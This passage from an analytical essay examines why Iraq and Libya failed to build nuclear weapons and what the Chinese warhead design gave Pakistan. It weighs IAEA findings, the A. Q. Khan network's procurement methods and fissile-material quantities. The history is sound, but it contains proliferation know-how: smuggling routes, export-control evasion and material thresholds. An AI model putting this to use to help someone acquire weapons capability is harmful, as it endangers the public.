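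All 7.3 g of HEU came from one research machine in 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme who later spoke to Albright at length, called this a trick to quiet critics of Jaffar, whose project was far behind schedule. Albright found that this explanation fits the production records, in which the HEU appears suddenly in one period and never again. Hamza is not always reliable, however. He also claimed that work on gaseous diffusion continued and made progress in the 1990s, but the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion, and *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 report, found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme.

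That chapter also puts Tarmiya's output at "micrograms" of enriched uranium, but Iraq declared hundreds of grams. Even after Iraq revised some of its monthly figures downwards in 1996, the best month came to about 120 g. Either amount was far too small for a weapon.

### The German specialists

The centrifuge programme began in 1987, when Mahdi al Ubeidy's group, which had been working on gaseous diffusion, quarrelled with Jaffar, left his organisation and came under Kamel. Many inspectors attributed the split to a clash of personalities and to the group's doubts about calutrons. According to Hamza, Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium in the laboratory, failed, and blamed Jaffar for not supporting him.

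H+H Metalform, one of the German companies already selling missile technology to Kamel's officials, found Ubeidy the specialists he needed. In August 1988 Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, who had worked on centrifuges for the German company MAN, came to Baghdad with secret drawings. Stemmler also supplied about 70 classified reports. Starting in 1989, Karl Heinz Schaab brought about 90 more, along with parts, and helped assemble the first prototype. The Iraqis particularly valued Schaab because he was "very good with his hands". About 20 Iraqis took courses at another German firm, where some secretly entered restricted areas and copied the layout of the pipework.

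By the spring of 1990 the group had a centrifuge spinning, and in July it began a test with uranium gas. The calutron engineers had needed about four years to separate their first uranium. Judging by this comparison, experienced people seem to have been more useful than documents, but the Germans also supplied important components, some of which Iraqi workshops had not yet learned to make.

The drawings were also incomplete, so the Iraqis had to work out the specifications of some parts themselves. They had first built a less efficient centrifuge from published American research, and did not realise that badly made parts were slowing it until they bought a sophisticated testing machine from Germany. One of them said that without the experience of building this first centrifuge, the team might not have understood the better design or the Germans' advice.

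Late in 1988 Iraq decided to order equipment for a centrifuge factory, though it had no proven centrifuge. Some of the orders were bound to become useless as the design changed. But by buying early, Iraq got many items before other governments understood what it was doing and tightened their export controls. The embargo after the invasion of Kuwait blocked the rest. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) reports that a Swiss machine for making centrifuge parts travelled through Singapore to Jordan and stayed there until investigators found it in November 1995.

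Iraq's stated goal was a plant of 1,000 centrifuges by 1994, which would have made 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The head of the centrifuge programme told Albright that this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Albright thought him too pessimistic, because so much equipment and advice was arriving just before the war. The programme's experts expected to reject a high proportion of the machines they made.

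### The plan to use reactor fuel

Iraq formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988, though in April 1987 Kamel had set up a group to study the steps involved. The group's first outline design was too heavy for any Iraqi missile, and the group was ordered to cut the weight to about a tonne. In August 1988 Iraq began building a centre for weapons research and production at Al Atheer.

The IAEA concluded that under the long-term plan, Iraq could not have had a device containing its own HEU before late 1992. In mid-August 1990, shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered the programme to extract HEU from the research-reactor fuel instead, which would be faster. Kamel wanted a finished explosive within six months. This effort directly tested whether fissile material was what Iraq lacked.

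The fuel originally contained 39.5 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of about 84%. That is about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities, though the reactors had since used up some of it. The plan divided the work among three teams:

- Chemists were to extract the uranium from the fuel. They installed a plant at Tuwaitha and had it ready for radioactive material on the eve of the first air raids.
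- The centrifuge group was to enrich part of the uranium further, using about 50 machines. It was months behind, with only about 20 usable rotors, and in December 1990 it expected to start in July 1991.
- The weapons group was to finish the device. It had not settled the design of the explosives and had still to turn the uranium into bomb parts. According to Hamza, it was also working out whether it could use uranium that the centrifuges had not enriched further.

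The chemists planned to process one fuel element a day, which would have taken almost six months. An IAEA inspector thought they could have dissolved the fuel faster, but Albright notes that they may not have needed to, because the weapons group was running late. They had cut the ends off one fuel element and extracted nothing before bombs destroyed the plant.

Several inspectors estimated that Iraq could have finished a device between the middle and the end of 1991. The diverted fuel would have saved at least a year compared with the IAEA's earliest date for home-made uranium. Albright projected that Iraq would make enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995, so the saving might have been about four years. Fissile material was therefore the limiting factor in the long-term programme. With the fuel in hand, the limiting factor would have been weaponisation, which was months behind.

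The Federation of American Scientists' 1998 page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* ends with the sentence "All Iraq lacks for a nuclear bomb is the fissile material." The IAEA was more cautious when it reported to the Security Council in January 2003. It said that Iraq had made "major progress" in weaponisation before the 1991 Gulf War but that "significant hurdles" had remained.

The IAEA's wording fits the 1990 plan better. In estimating a date, the inspectors assumed that the weapons group would solve every remaining problem, and Albright calls the estimate highly uncertain. The programme had also missed earlier deadlines: Tarmiya was at least a year late, and the six-month plan had slipped by several months before the bombing. Another similar delay would have delayed the device until 1992. Processing losses made a second bomb from the same fuel unlikely, and a warhead small enough for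 a missile would have taken significantly longer than the device.

The plan also showed how few skilled people Iraq had. After September 1990 many engineers and technicians moved from Tarmiya to Tuwaitha to help build the extraction plant, so that Iraq could get at the reactor fuel sooner. Their move slowed the installation of calutrons and so delayed Iraq's own supply of uranium.

### Bad management or too little time?

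Hymans treats Iraq as a leading example of a ruler damaging his scientists' professionalism, and its history includes several episodes of the kind he describes. Two senior scientists fought over resources and appealed to Kamel, the president's son-in-law. Kamel also set a deadline that the inspectors thought impossible, and a research machine apparently made HEU for show.

Other evidence counts against him. The monthly progress reports plainly recorded breakdowns and poor output, so engineers were not hiding failure from everyone, which Kampani feared would happen in a secret programme. Interference was also not always harmful. Ubeidy's move to Kamel's organisation resulted from a feud, but it gave him access to the German suppliers, and Albright considers the centrifuge programme Iraq's most successful attempt to make fissile material.

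Whether Iraq was slow also depends on when its project began. Hymans dates it from 1982, nine years before the Gulf War. But Iraq said that it decided to build weapons only in 1988, and the Iraq Survey Group found that it took few serious steps until the last year or so of its war with Iran, which ended the same year. If the project is dated from 1987, when Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya, it had less than four years, about as long as the Soviet Union needed with far greater resources. By that count, Iraq's failure to finish a bomb by January 1991 is not good evidence of mismanagement.

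*Unclear Physics* (2016), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, compares Iraq with Libya using archives and interviews with scientists and officials. According to the Wilson Center's announcement of a seminar on the book, she argues that state capacity, roughly a government's ability to plan and run such a project, was crucial to both programmes, and that Iraq "almost managed it" while Libya did not come close. Both programmes were well funded and had foreign help, as Asmussen points out in a Norwegian review of the book, so money cannot explain the difference.

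A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suspected that Saddam was ambivalent about the weapons and always put the regime's ideology ahead of them. This could explain the slow start. But the Iraq Survey Group wrote that he had shown over two decades that he was committed to getting a nuclear weapon.

Braut-Hegghammer's account is compatible with the argument that fissile material was the limit. Poor management and a shortage of trained staff help explain why Iraq was still so far from producing its own HEU in 1990, and the lack of HEU explains why it had no bomb. Albright projected that, without the war, Iraq would have had enough weapon-grade uranium for about 14 bombs by the end of 1999. A first bomb in 1995 would have taken thirteen years, counted from 1982, which fits Hymans's claim that later projects were slow but would not have been a failure.

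### What happened to the skills after 1991

According to FAS, inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and more than 1,900 pieces of equipment, and by February 1994 they had taken all known weapon-usable material out of Iraq. In 1993, however, the CIA thought that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, although Albright put the number of key people at only a few hundred. The CIA estimated that without sanctions and inspections Iraq could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in five to seven years. Albright thought that material bought illegally abroad could cut this to less than one year.

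Saddam tried to keep this expertise. From about 1992 his government moved many of the scientists to related work in military industry and stopped them from leaving their jobs or the country. It raised their pay in the late 1990s and put money into university research. Two scientists who had worked on enrichment kept documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, hoping the work would resume.

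The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had "progressively decayed" after 1991. It judged that nobody had worked on weapon design since that year, and it found no ability to make the uranium parts of a bomb. The IAEA reported in 2003 that at most of the sites inspectors had revisited to look for changes since 1998, the equipment and laboratories had deteriorated so far that nuclear work would have required substantial renovation. Iraq also gave the agency a list of 214 people from the old programme, with their current workplaces, and inspectors recognised most of the names.

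These findings are evidence that know-how fades without facilities, but they do not measure how fast. The Survey Group did not say how much of the decline came from scientists forgetting what they knew and how much from the loss of workshops and material. It also relied partly on post-invasion interviews with Iraqi scientists, who had reasons to play down what they could still do. Seven years after the 1991 war, the IAEA still regarded the experienced staff as "a considerable intellectual resource".

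The decline is striking because Iraq had taken most of the precautions it could. It had kept people together in technical jobs and retained a mass of documents, at least until 1995, but it could not let them practise on real machines and material. Even so, American officials did not treat the knowledge as gone. In *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*, Kerr reports that the CIA's last account of the search, in April 2005, still listed missing Iraqi scientists among the "residual proliferation risks".

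## What did Libya get from the equipment it bought?

Libya had few engineers, unlike Iraq, which had a large nuclear staff and bought mainly what its engineers could not yet make. Libya tried to buy almost everything: centrifuges, uranium gas to feed them and a workshop to make more centrifuges. Its supplier was the network of A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up nuclear weapons, and it then showed inspectors what it had bought.

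The IAEA spent almost five years checking Libya's account. It published its findings in several reports titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, including two from May and August 2004 and a final one from 2008. Libya at first left out its earliest dealings with Khan. As Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, it corrected its story only after members of the network had told inspectors something different. Inspectors could check Libya's account of the later deliveries against shipping papers, payments and the equipment itself. Few documents survive from the 1980s, so that part of the history depends more on Libya's word.

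### How Khan's network worked

Khan set up the network in the 1970s to supply Pakistan, whose own industry was too weak to make centrifuges. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), he brought home centrifuge information he had stolen or otherwise acquired in Europe, then bought parts through European businessmen. He later used the same contacts to sell abroad. Khan has admitted that his main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. An intermediary also offered Khan's help to Iraq in October 1990, but the Iraqi weapons programme suspected a trap and asked for a sample. Former leaders of the programme said the sample never came.

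The most detailed account of the middlemen is a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). It relies heavily on B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who told the police that he had arranged shipments for Khan. It describes a loose network with no fixed hierarchy. Middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain each found particular items, often from companies that did not know what the goods were for, and sent them through Dubai. Tahir had a reason to play down how organised the network was, but the IAEA's investigation found a similar division of labour, in which the centrifuge know-how came from one source and intermediaries placed orders with manufacturers elsewhere. According to the IAEA, companies or individuals in thirteen countries supplied the largest order.

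One manufacturer, a Malaysian engineering company with about 30 permanent staff, made 14 types of centrifuge part and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. According to the police, a Swiss consultant named Urs Tinner took back the drawings whenever a part was finished, and took his computer's hard disk when he left in October 2003. The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but Malaysian nuclear experts also found it hard to tell from photographs what the parts were for.

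The network could therefore buy precision work without teaching the workers anything about centrifuges. This suited its business, but it meant the skill to assemble and run the machines had to come from elsewhere.

### What Libya ordered

Libya had plenty of uranium long before it could enrich any. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. Centrifuges spin uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), so a chemical plant must first convert the concentrate. Libya ordered a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1984. The plant arrived without assembly or operating instructions, and without the equipment for making UF6 that Libya had also ordered. Libyan staff assembled most of it in 1998 and tested it in 2002, but never with uranium.

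A European expert helped Libyan technicians design a centrifuge from the early 1980s until he left in 1992. Libya says they never produced one that worked, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this. Libya therefore gained very little from his help, although he stayed far longer than Iraq's German specialists did.

Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell the country centrifuge technology. The official turned him down because he thought Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya reconsidered, and by January 1991 it had bought drawings and some parts for an older Pakistani centrifuge, which it called the L-1. Libya felt it had overpaid for the information. United Nations sanctions disrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

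Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of a newer model, the L-2, though Albright and Hinderstein report that one was unfit for use with UF6. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2 machines and later doubled the order. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant with 10,000 of them could have made enough HEU for more than ten weapons a year. Each machine has about 100 parts, so the network had to supply about a million parts.

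The network also sold Libya a workshop, called Project 1001, that would make spare parts and additional centrifuges. According to Tahir, a middleman twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use one of the workshop's machines.

### What Libya had in December 2003

By the time Libya renounced the programme it had not enriched any uranium. The IAEA's reports and Albright and Hinderstein's account show how much of each purchase had arrived:

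| Purchase | What Libya ordered | What had arrived | What Libya had done with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 220 machines | 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 | Tested single machines and begun three linked groups |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 machines | Two test machines and many parts, but no rotating parts for the main order | Left the parts in their boxes |
| UF6 | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | Stored it |
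| Conversion plant | A plant that could make UF6 | Most of a plant, without the UF6 section | Tested it without uranium |
| Workshop | Machines for making centrifuge parts | Much of the equipment | Sent technicians abroad for training |

Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on some of the centrifuges. Libya said the equipment was already contaminated when it arrived. The IAEA accepted this explanation after analysing centrifuge parts that Pakistan sent it in 2005.

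The shortage of UF6 would have stopped Libya even if every centrifuge had worked. Natural uranium makes up about two-thirds of the weight of UF6, and 0.7% of that uranium is uranium-235:

2,000 kg of UF6 × 0.68 × 0.007 ≈ 10 kg of uranium-235

This is less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, and a real plant would not recover all of it. The full 20 tonnes would have contained about four significant quantities. To keep a plant of 10,000 machines running, Libya would have needed either regular deliveries from the network or its own conversion plant to make UF6.

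The network had supplied explicit knowledge more freely. Libya gave inspectors two compact disks, one for each type of centrifuge, with drawings and manuals for assembly and testing. Libyan staff had also taken courses abroad in welding, gas handling, quality control and computer-controlled machining. But Libya told the IAEA that nobody had given its staff practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

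Libya also had no group that could build a weapon. It had received warhead documents from the network, but said it had never acted on them. Inspectors visited missile factories, universities and technical institutes, and found that some of these sites had useful machine tools but none had the dedicated means to make weapon parts. Libyan officials said that the missile organisation had never worked with the one in charge of the bomb. The IAEA concluded in 2008 that Libya could not design or manufacture the components of a nuclear weapon.

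### A state without working institutions

Braut-Hegghammer blames Libya's failure to get the bomb on the way Muammar Gaddafi governed. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks, she writes that he dismantled most state institutions during his Cultural Revolution of the 1970s. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her book from the Stanford research centre CISAC, calls this an effort to create a "stateless state". The effort concentrated power in his hands but left few officials who could plan a complex project, check its progress or correct its mistakes.

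Many of her examples are mundane. Scientists often did not come to work, and the government had too few of them to dismiss those who stayed away. It hired foreigners, including Egyptians who went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt. Telephones, photocopiers and laboratory equipment broke, and nobody knew how to repair them. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unreliable electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor because the Libyans could not filter its cooling water.

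The IAEA's investigation partly supports this account. Responsibility for the nuclear programme moved between government bodies several times from 1986 to 2003, and Libya said it had lost administrative records as a result. That explanation was convenient for Libya, but it also fits Braut-Hegghammer's description of the state. The same person had run the programme since 1995, however, which gave it some continuity.

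Institutions are only part of her explanation. According to a seminar summary from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, she thinks neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made the bomb his top priority. Libya also could not educate enough scientists and engineers, a problem that a better-run ministry might have taken a generation to solve.

Dennis focuses on the skill that Khan could not deliver, and asks whether supplying it would have required an outpost of the Pakistani weapons complex in Libya. He compares the purchase with the advanced weapons that Gaddafi bought from the West and that nobody in his armed forces could use. If Khan had sent the specialists, Libya would have depended on him for every skill and might not even have noticed that some of the goods were defective.

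Besides the unsuitable L-2, Libya received a problematic cylinder of UF6, one of two small ones it bought. It turned out to contain depleted uranium, which has even less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The network may have meant the L-2 and this cylinder only for testing, so they do not prove that it cheated Libya. According to Tahir, though, Libya also paid for pipes for the workshop that a middleman failed to obtain.

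Braut-Hegghammer and Dennis describe different parts of the same problem. Libya needed both people who had worked with centrifuges and an organisation that would make them come to work, give them reliable electricity and tell its leaders the truth about their results. The European expert's ten years in Libya suggest that the organisation mattered more, since one skilled person could do little without it.

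### Would the network have finished the job?

Investigators' findings do not fit the claim by American officials that one more large shipment would have given Libya everything it needed to begin building bombs soon (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The officials made this claim while announcing a success for their own policy.

They probably meant the shipment on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies arranged for the ship to go to the Italian port of Taranto, where the authorities removed five containers. The Malaysian police listed only casings, flanges and other stationary parts from this cargo, so Libya would still have had no rotating parts for the L-2 order if it had arrived. Inspectors also learned of a consignment of equipment for handling UF6 that never reached Libya, and some of the network's suppliers, including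 those in South Africa, were still preparing parts of the plant. A container of L-2 parts that the authorities had missed arrived in Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it.

Albright and Hinderstein make a better case that Libya could have succeeded. They point out that the network had promised a complete plant and continuing technical help in assembling and running it. They argue that Libya could have been making significant amounts of HEU by the end of the decade if it had carried on and nobody had exposed the network. Khan's suppliers had equipped Pakistan, so the network knew what a working plant required. But Libya would have had to rely on the network's specialists for much longer than Pakistan, which had Khan himself and a large staff.

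Libyan officials were just as optimistic. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of them in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she reports that the programme's leader and one of Gaddafi's sons both thought Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon, which she calls "clearly unrealistic". The two men had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted the United States and Britain to value what Libya had given up.

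Libya gave up the programme through negotiation, not because its engineers admitted defeat. It had offered to discuss the programme with the United States in the 1990s, and talks with Washington and London began before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Gaddafi's advisers hoped that giving it up would end the sanctions on Libya's oil industry and bring Western support for his government. Libya was still taking deliveries while it negotiated, and nobody can know how well it would have run the L-2 plant.

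The L-1 machines are a fairer test of what Libya could do, because it had complete ones. It received 20 in 1997 and did not run one successfully until October 2000, according to the IAEA's final report. The May 2004 report mentions two successful tests, both in 2002. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis therefore overstated the failure slightly when he told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "weren't able to even get the centrifuges that they bought working". But Libya planned to link the machines in groups of 9, 19 and 64, and it had not completed any of these groups by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons, although the smallest needed fewer than half of the 20 complete machines.

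Inspectors found pieces of crashed rotors and at least one L-1 casing that had been in service in the supplier's country until 1987. Worn machines may explain some of the failures. Even so, five years is a long time to have 20 assembled centrifuges without completing a group of nine, and Libya had some UF6 to put in them from 2000.

Ready-made equipment saved Libya the work of developing a centrifuge, but Libya still had to learn to run one, and did so very slowly. Iraq's centrifuge group, which had trained engineers and German advisers but much less finished equipment, took about three years from starting work to testing a machine with uranium gas. Libya had complete machines for six years without ever putting uranium in them.

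## What did the Chinese warhead design do for those who received it?

Libya never acted on its warhead documents, which probably came from China. China tested a missile warhead in 1966 and gave the plans to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and A. Q. Khan's network later sold a copy to Libya. In Switzerland, investigators found plans for more advanced weapons on the computers of a family that had worked for the network. Pakistan had weapons engineers and was close to making its own HEU, while Libya had no weapons engineers and no HEU, so comparing the two helps show how useful a proven design is to different owners.

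The evidence for these transfers is uneven, and governments have denied some of them:

| Transfer | Best public evidence | Denials and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead design, from China to Pakistan, early 1980s | The papers found in Libya, as officials described them to the press | China denies helping any country get nuclear weapons |
| HEU for two bombs, from China to Pakistan, 1981 or 1982 | A. Q. Khan's written accounts | China and Pakistan deny it |
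| Warhead design, from the network to Libya, late 2001 or early 2002 | An IAEA report and the papers themselves | A few important parts were missing |
| Weapon plans, from the network to the Tinner family, by 2004 | Swiss government and parliamentary records | A. Q. Khan denies supplying them |
| Instructions for shaping uranium metal, from the network to Iran | An IAEA report and Iran's own admission | Iran says it never asked for them |

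### What China gave Pakistan

In 1982 a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi with weapon-grade uranium in five steel boxes, according to Smith and Warrick's November 2009 Washington Post report, *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*. The uranium came with the blueprint of a simple weapon that China had already tested. The report relied on A. Q. Khan's own accounts, and the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald quotes him as writing that the Chinese gave 50 kg, "enough for two weapons". The IAEA's planning figure is about 28 kg per bomb, which would make 50 kg slightly too little for two.

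Khan wrote some of these notes for Pakistani intelligence after his detention in 2004, and wrote separately to his wife. He had a reason to show that Pakistan's leaders had approved his foreign dealings. Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009) reported that Pakistan's foreign ministry called the story "baseless".

American records support part of his account. The National Security Archive (2004) published documents showing that in 1982 Chinese diplomats would not give an "unequivocal answer" about weapons aid to Pakistan. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) quotes a 1983 State Department report that concluded the two countries had cooperated on fissile material "and possibly also nuclear weapon design", so American analysts were more certain at the time about the help with material than about the help with design. Officials told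 Smith and Warrick that they had known of the uranium transfer for decades.

Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no case besides China's gift to Pakistan in which a nuclear-weapon state had given HEU to a non-nuclear country for military use. In return, according to Khan, Chinese specialists came to his laboratory to learn about European centrifuges, and Pakistanis helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China.

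Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass* (2012), a history of the Pakistani programme, dates the gift to 1981 and explains why Pakistan wanted it. That year Israel bombed the Osirak reactor and some of Pakistan's centrifuges crashed. President Zia-ul-Haq concluded that an attack or a natural disaster could wreck the programme, so he sent a general and A. Q. Khan to ask China for a design and bomb-grade material.

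*Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017) reproduces from the book a letter in which A. Q. Khan lists a further gift of UF6 gas, 10 tonnes of it natural and 5 tonnes enriched to 3%. The enriched gas alone contained about 100 kg of uranium-235, more than twice as much as the HEU, but Pakistan would have had to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

### The papers in Libya

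Libya gave up its warhead documents at the end of 2003 in two plastic shopping bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) describes one bag of drawings and another of instructions. Most of the papers were in English, a few contained Chinese text, and some were copies of copies. An expert who had seen them said they were "just what you'd have on the factory floor", with directions for fastening the parts together.

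This was the kind of detail the British laser builders in Collins's study had lacked. Notes in the package also suggested that Chinese specialists had advised Pakistani scientists over several years, so Pakistan had received teaching as well as documents.

In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA said that the papers, interviews and information from Pakistan had revealed the "likely origin and transfer route" of most of the sensitive material, but it did not name the country of origin. The attribution to China therefore rests mainly on officials and experts who spoke to the press, most of them anonymously.

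According to Feroz Khan, the network sold a design that A. Q. Khan's laboratory had created in secret. But Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, identifies the design as the Chinese warhead of 1966 and finds no obvious sign of Pakistani work in it. The Chinese text fits Albright's account better, though a laboratory that had adapted a Chinese design could also have kept Chinese papers with it.

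Investigators disagreed about why parts of the design were missing. Some thought the network was withholding them until Libya paid more, and others thought the whole package was a free extra for a customer buying centrifuges. Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not studied the papers seriously and did not know anything was missing.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, the network sold the plans at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and that Libya was probably a customer. The same agencies later had centrifuge parts taken off a ship in Italy, but the drawings fit in a shopping bag and were much harder to intercept.

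### The Tinner files

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and papers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. Urs was the consultant who had taken back the drawings at the Malaysian factory. Albright reports that the files held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data, including designs for weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in Libya's drawings.

*Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a Swiss parliamentary oversight body, refers to construction plans for nuclear weapons that reached the Tinner family through the Khan network. American and UN officials confirmed that the computers held blueprints for at least two types of weapon, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*.

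The evidence that Pakistan was the source of the second design is weaker. Albright writes that when a senior IAEA official told Pakistani officials about the design, they were shocked and realised that it must have come from their own arsenal. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* notes that the IAEA would neither confirm nor deny that a second design existed. Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans* reports that A. Q. Khan told a Zurich newspaper that neither he nor Pakistan had anything to do with the Tinners' plans. Feroz Khan considers the question open.

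The Swiss government decided on 14 November 2007 to destroy all the seized material, and the IAEA supervised the work. The government said it wanted to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. According to the German broadcaster DW, the IAEA had told the government to destroy them or give them to one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Members of the Swiss parliament replied that no international rule required Switzerland to destroy them.

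The case was politically awkward because the Tinners had worked for the CIA. Hirter, writing in a Swiss political yearbook, records an allegation that the CIA had asked for the destruction to protect its informants. Albright thinks the family had not told the CIA about the weapon designs.

Destroying the seized files left copies in Swiss hands. At the end of 2008, federal prosecutors found copies in their own archive, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The authorities later destroyed these too, as Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports. A government that could overlook copies in its own offices had little chance of tracing any that the Tinners or their associates had stored elsewhere.

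The IAEA had the same worry about the whole network. In 2004 its spokesman said the agency needed to be certain that neither Libya nor the original suppliers had passed the design on, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over*. In 2008 the agency reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form. A senior IAEA official told Albright he doubted that the Tinners were the only people who had the files.

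Khan's associates had apparently been offering designs for a long time. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* discusses documents suggesting that their 1990 approach to Iraq included weapon plans. American officials worried that Iran had received Chinese design information, and Albright feared that North Korea had too, but neither he nor the IAEA's 2008 report identified another buyer.

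### Iran's uranium metal document

Iran received one document on weapon-making from the network. It covered turning enriched uranium into metal and shaping it, a step in weaponisation, but it was not a warhead design. The IAEA mentioned it in 2008 when noting that members of the network held more up-to-date papers on related work. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Tehran said it had never asked for the document and had found it among other papers it had bought.

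Iran's explanation is convenient but possible, because the network may have added weapon plans to Libya's order without being asked. Governments that suspect Iran cite the document as evidence that it wanted a bomb, but the document is weaker evidence of Iran's ability to build one. Dennis points to reports that Iran had a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, teach its engineers to make a different part of a weapon. If the reports are accurate, Iran wanted a teacher even though it had access to the network's documents.

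### Did the design speed up Pakistan's bomb?

Dennis judges that China's gift had "minimal effect" on the speed of Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb and recreate the tacit knowledge behind the Chinese one. But A. Q. Khan claimed that the package was close to a do-it-yourself kit and greatly sped up the work. Dennis gives no timetable to support his judgement. Khan had helped obtain the gift, so his claim also made his own role look more important.

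According to Feroz Khan's history, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, a rival of A. Q. Khan's laboratory, began design work in the 1970s with a few theoretical physicists who started from open literature, as Livermore's newcomers had. Their budget was so small that they paid some of the costs themselves. They had a theoretical design by the late 1970s, before the Chinese papers arrived.

In March 1983 the commission carried out its first successful "cold test", which sets off a complete device with natural uranium in place of HEU, so no nuclear explosion follows. A. Q. Khan's laboratory did the same a year later. The commission's veterans, many of whom Feroz Khan interviewed, had reasons to play down their rival and the Chinese. The commission's two dozen cold tests succeeded so often that some people suspected the staff of improving the results.

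According to A. Q. Khan, the Chinese HEU stayed in storage until 1985. By then Pakistan could enrich its own uranium and offered to return the borrowed HEU, but China told it to keep the material as a gift. Khan's laboratory then quickly made parts for two weapons. Pakistan had thus held both a design and enough material for about two bombs for three or four years without combining them.

Dennis would expect such a delay in a country that still had to learn the necessary skills. But Zia had asked for the material as insurance against losing his enrichment plant, and he did not need to use it as long as the plant was safe. He also postponed a full test because of an understanding he reached with the Reagan administration in 1981. The lack of an explosion before 1998 is therefore weak evidence about Pakistan's technical progress.

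The timetable suggests that the HEU helped Pakistan more than the design did. If the commission had a working device by 1983 and Pakistan could make its own HEU only in 1985, the Chinese material could have let Pakistan build its first bomb about two years sooner, including in an emergency. The Chinese design would have saved much less time, since Pakistan already had its own.

This calculation assumes that China contributed nothing to the commission's device, which is uncertain because its first cold test came after the Chinese papers had arrived. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* reports that Chinese scientists were also still working at Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1984. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* repeats a claim that China tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990. If this unconfirmed claim is true, the test gave Pakistan an assurance that no document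 could have given it.

The design may have helped more with later weapons than with the first one. Albright says that Pakistan developed its later warheads from the Chinese one. The device A. Q. Khan's laboratory had ready in 1984 was so large that only a cargo aircraft could carry it. Feroz Khan writes that the commission's engineers then reduced the Chinese bomb to less than half its original size, and that Pakistan had a weapon for its fighter aircraft by 1995. Pakistan took about a decade to make such a weapon, even with a finished design to start from.

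Pakistan's engineers also did not all have the same skills. Two weeks after the commission reluctantly handed its designs to a general for safekeeping, a man from A. Q. Khan's laboratory brought the same specifications to the explosives factory. Feroz Khan argues that the laboratory could not have made its bomb smaller without the commission's work. His evidence comes mainly from the commission's side, but it suggests that the laboratory still needed help after China had given it a complete design.

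### Would the design help anyone else?

Albright wrote that the advanced designs in Switzerland would simplify the task of building a weapon "for anyone who obtained them". This is plausible for a state with fissile material and engineers, particularly one that wants a warhead for a missile. He thought the designs would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles.

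Such a state would gain more from the workshop instructions, and from knowing that the weapon had worked, than from the drawings. Livermore's reviewers had not trusted the yield that its newcomers predicted on paper, but China had confirmed its warhead's yield by exploding it. That assurance applies only to a close copy, which the Soviet and British programmes show is hard to make. An engineer who changes a material or reduces the size has to test the design again.

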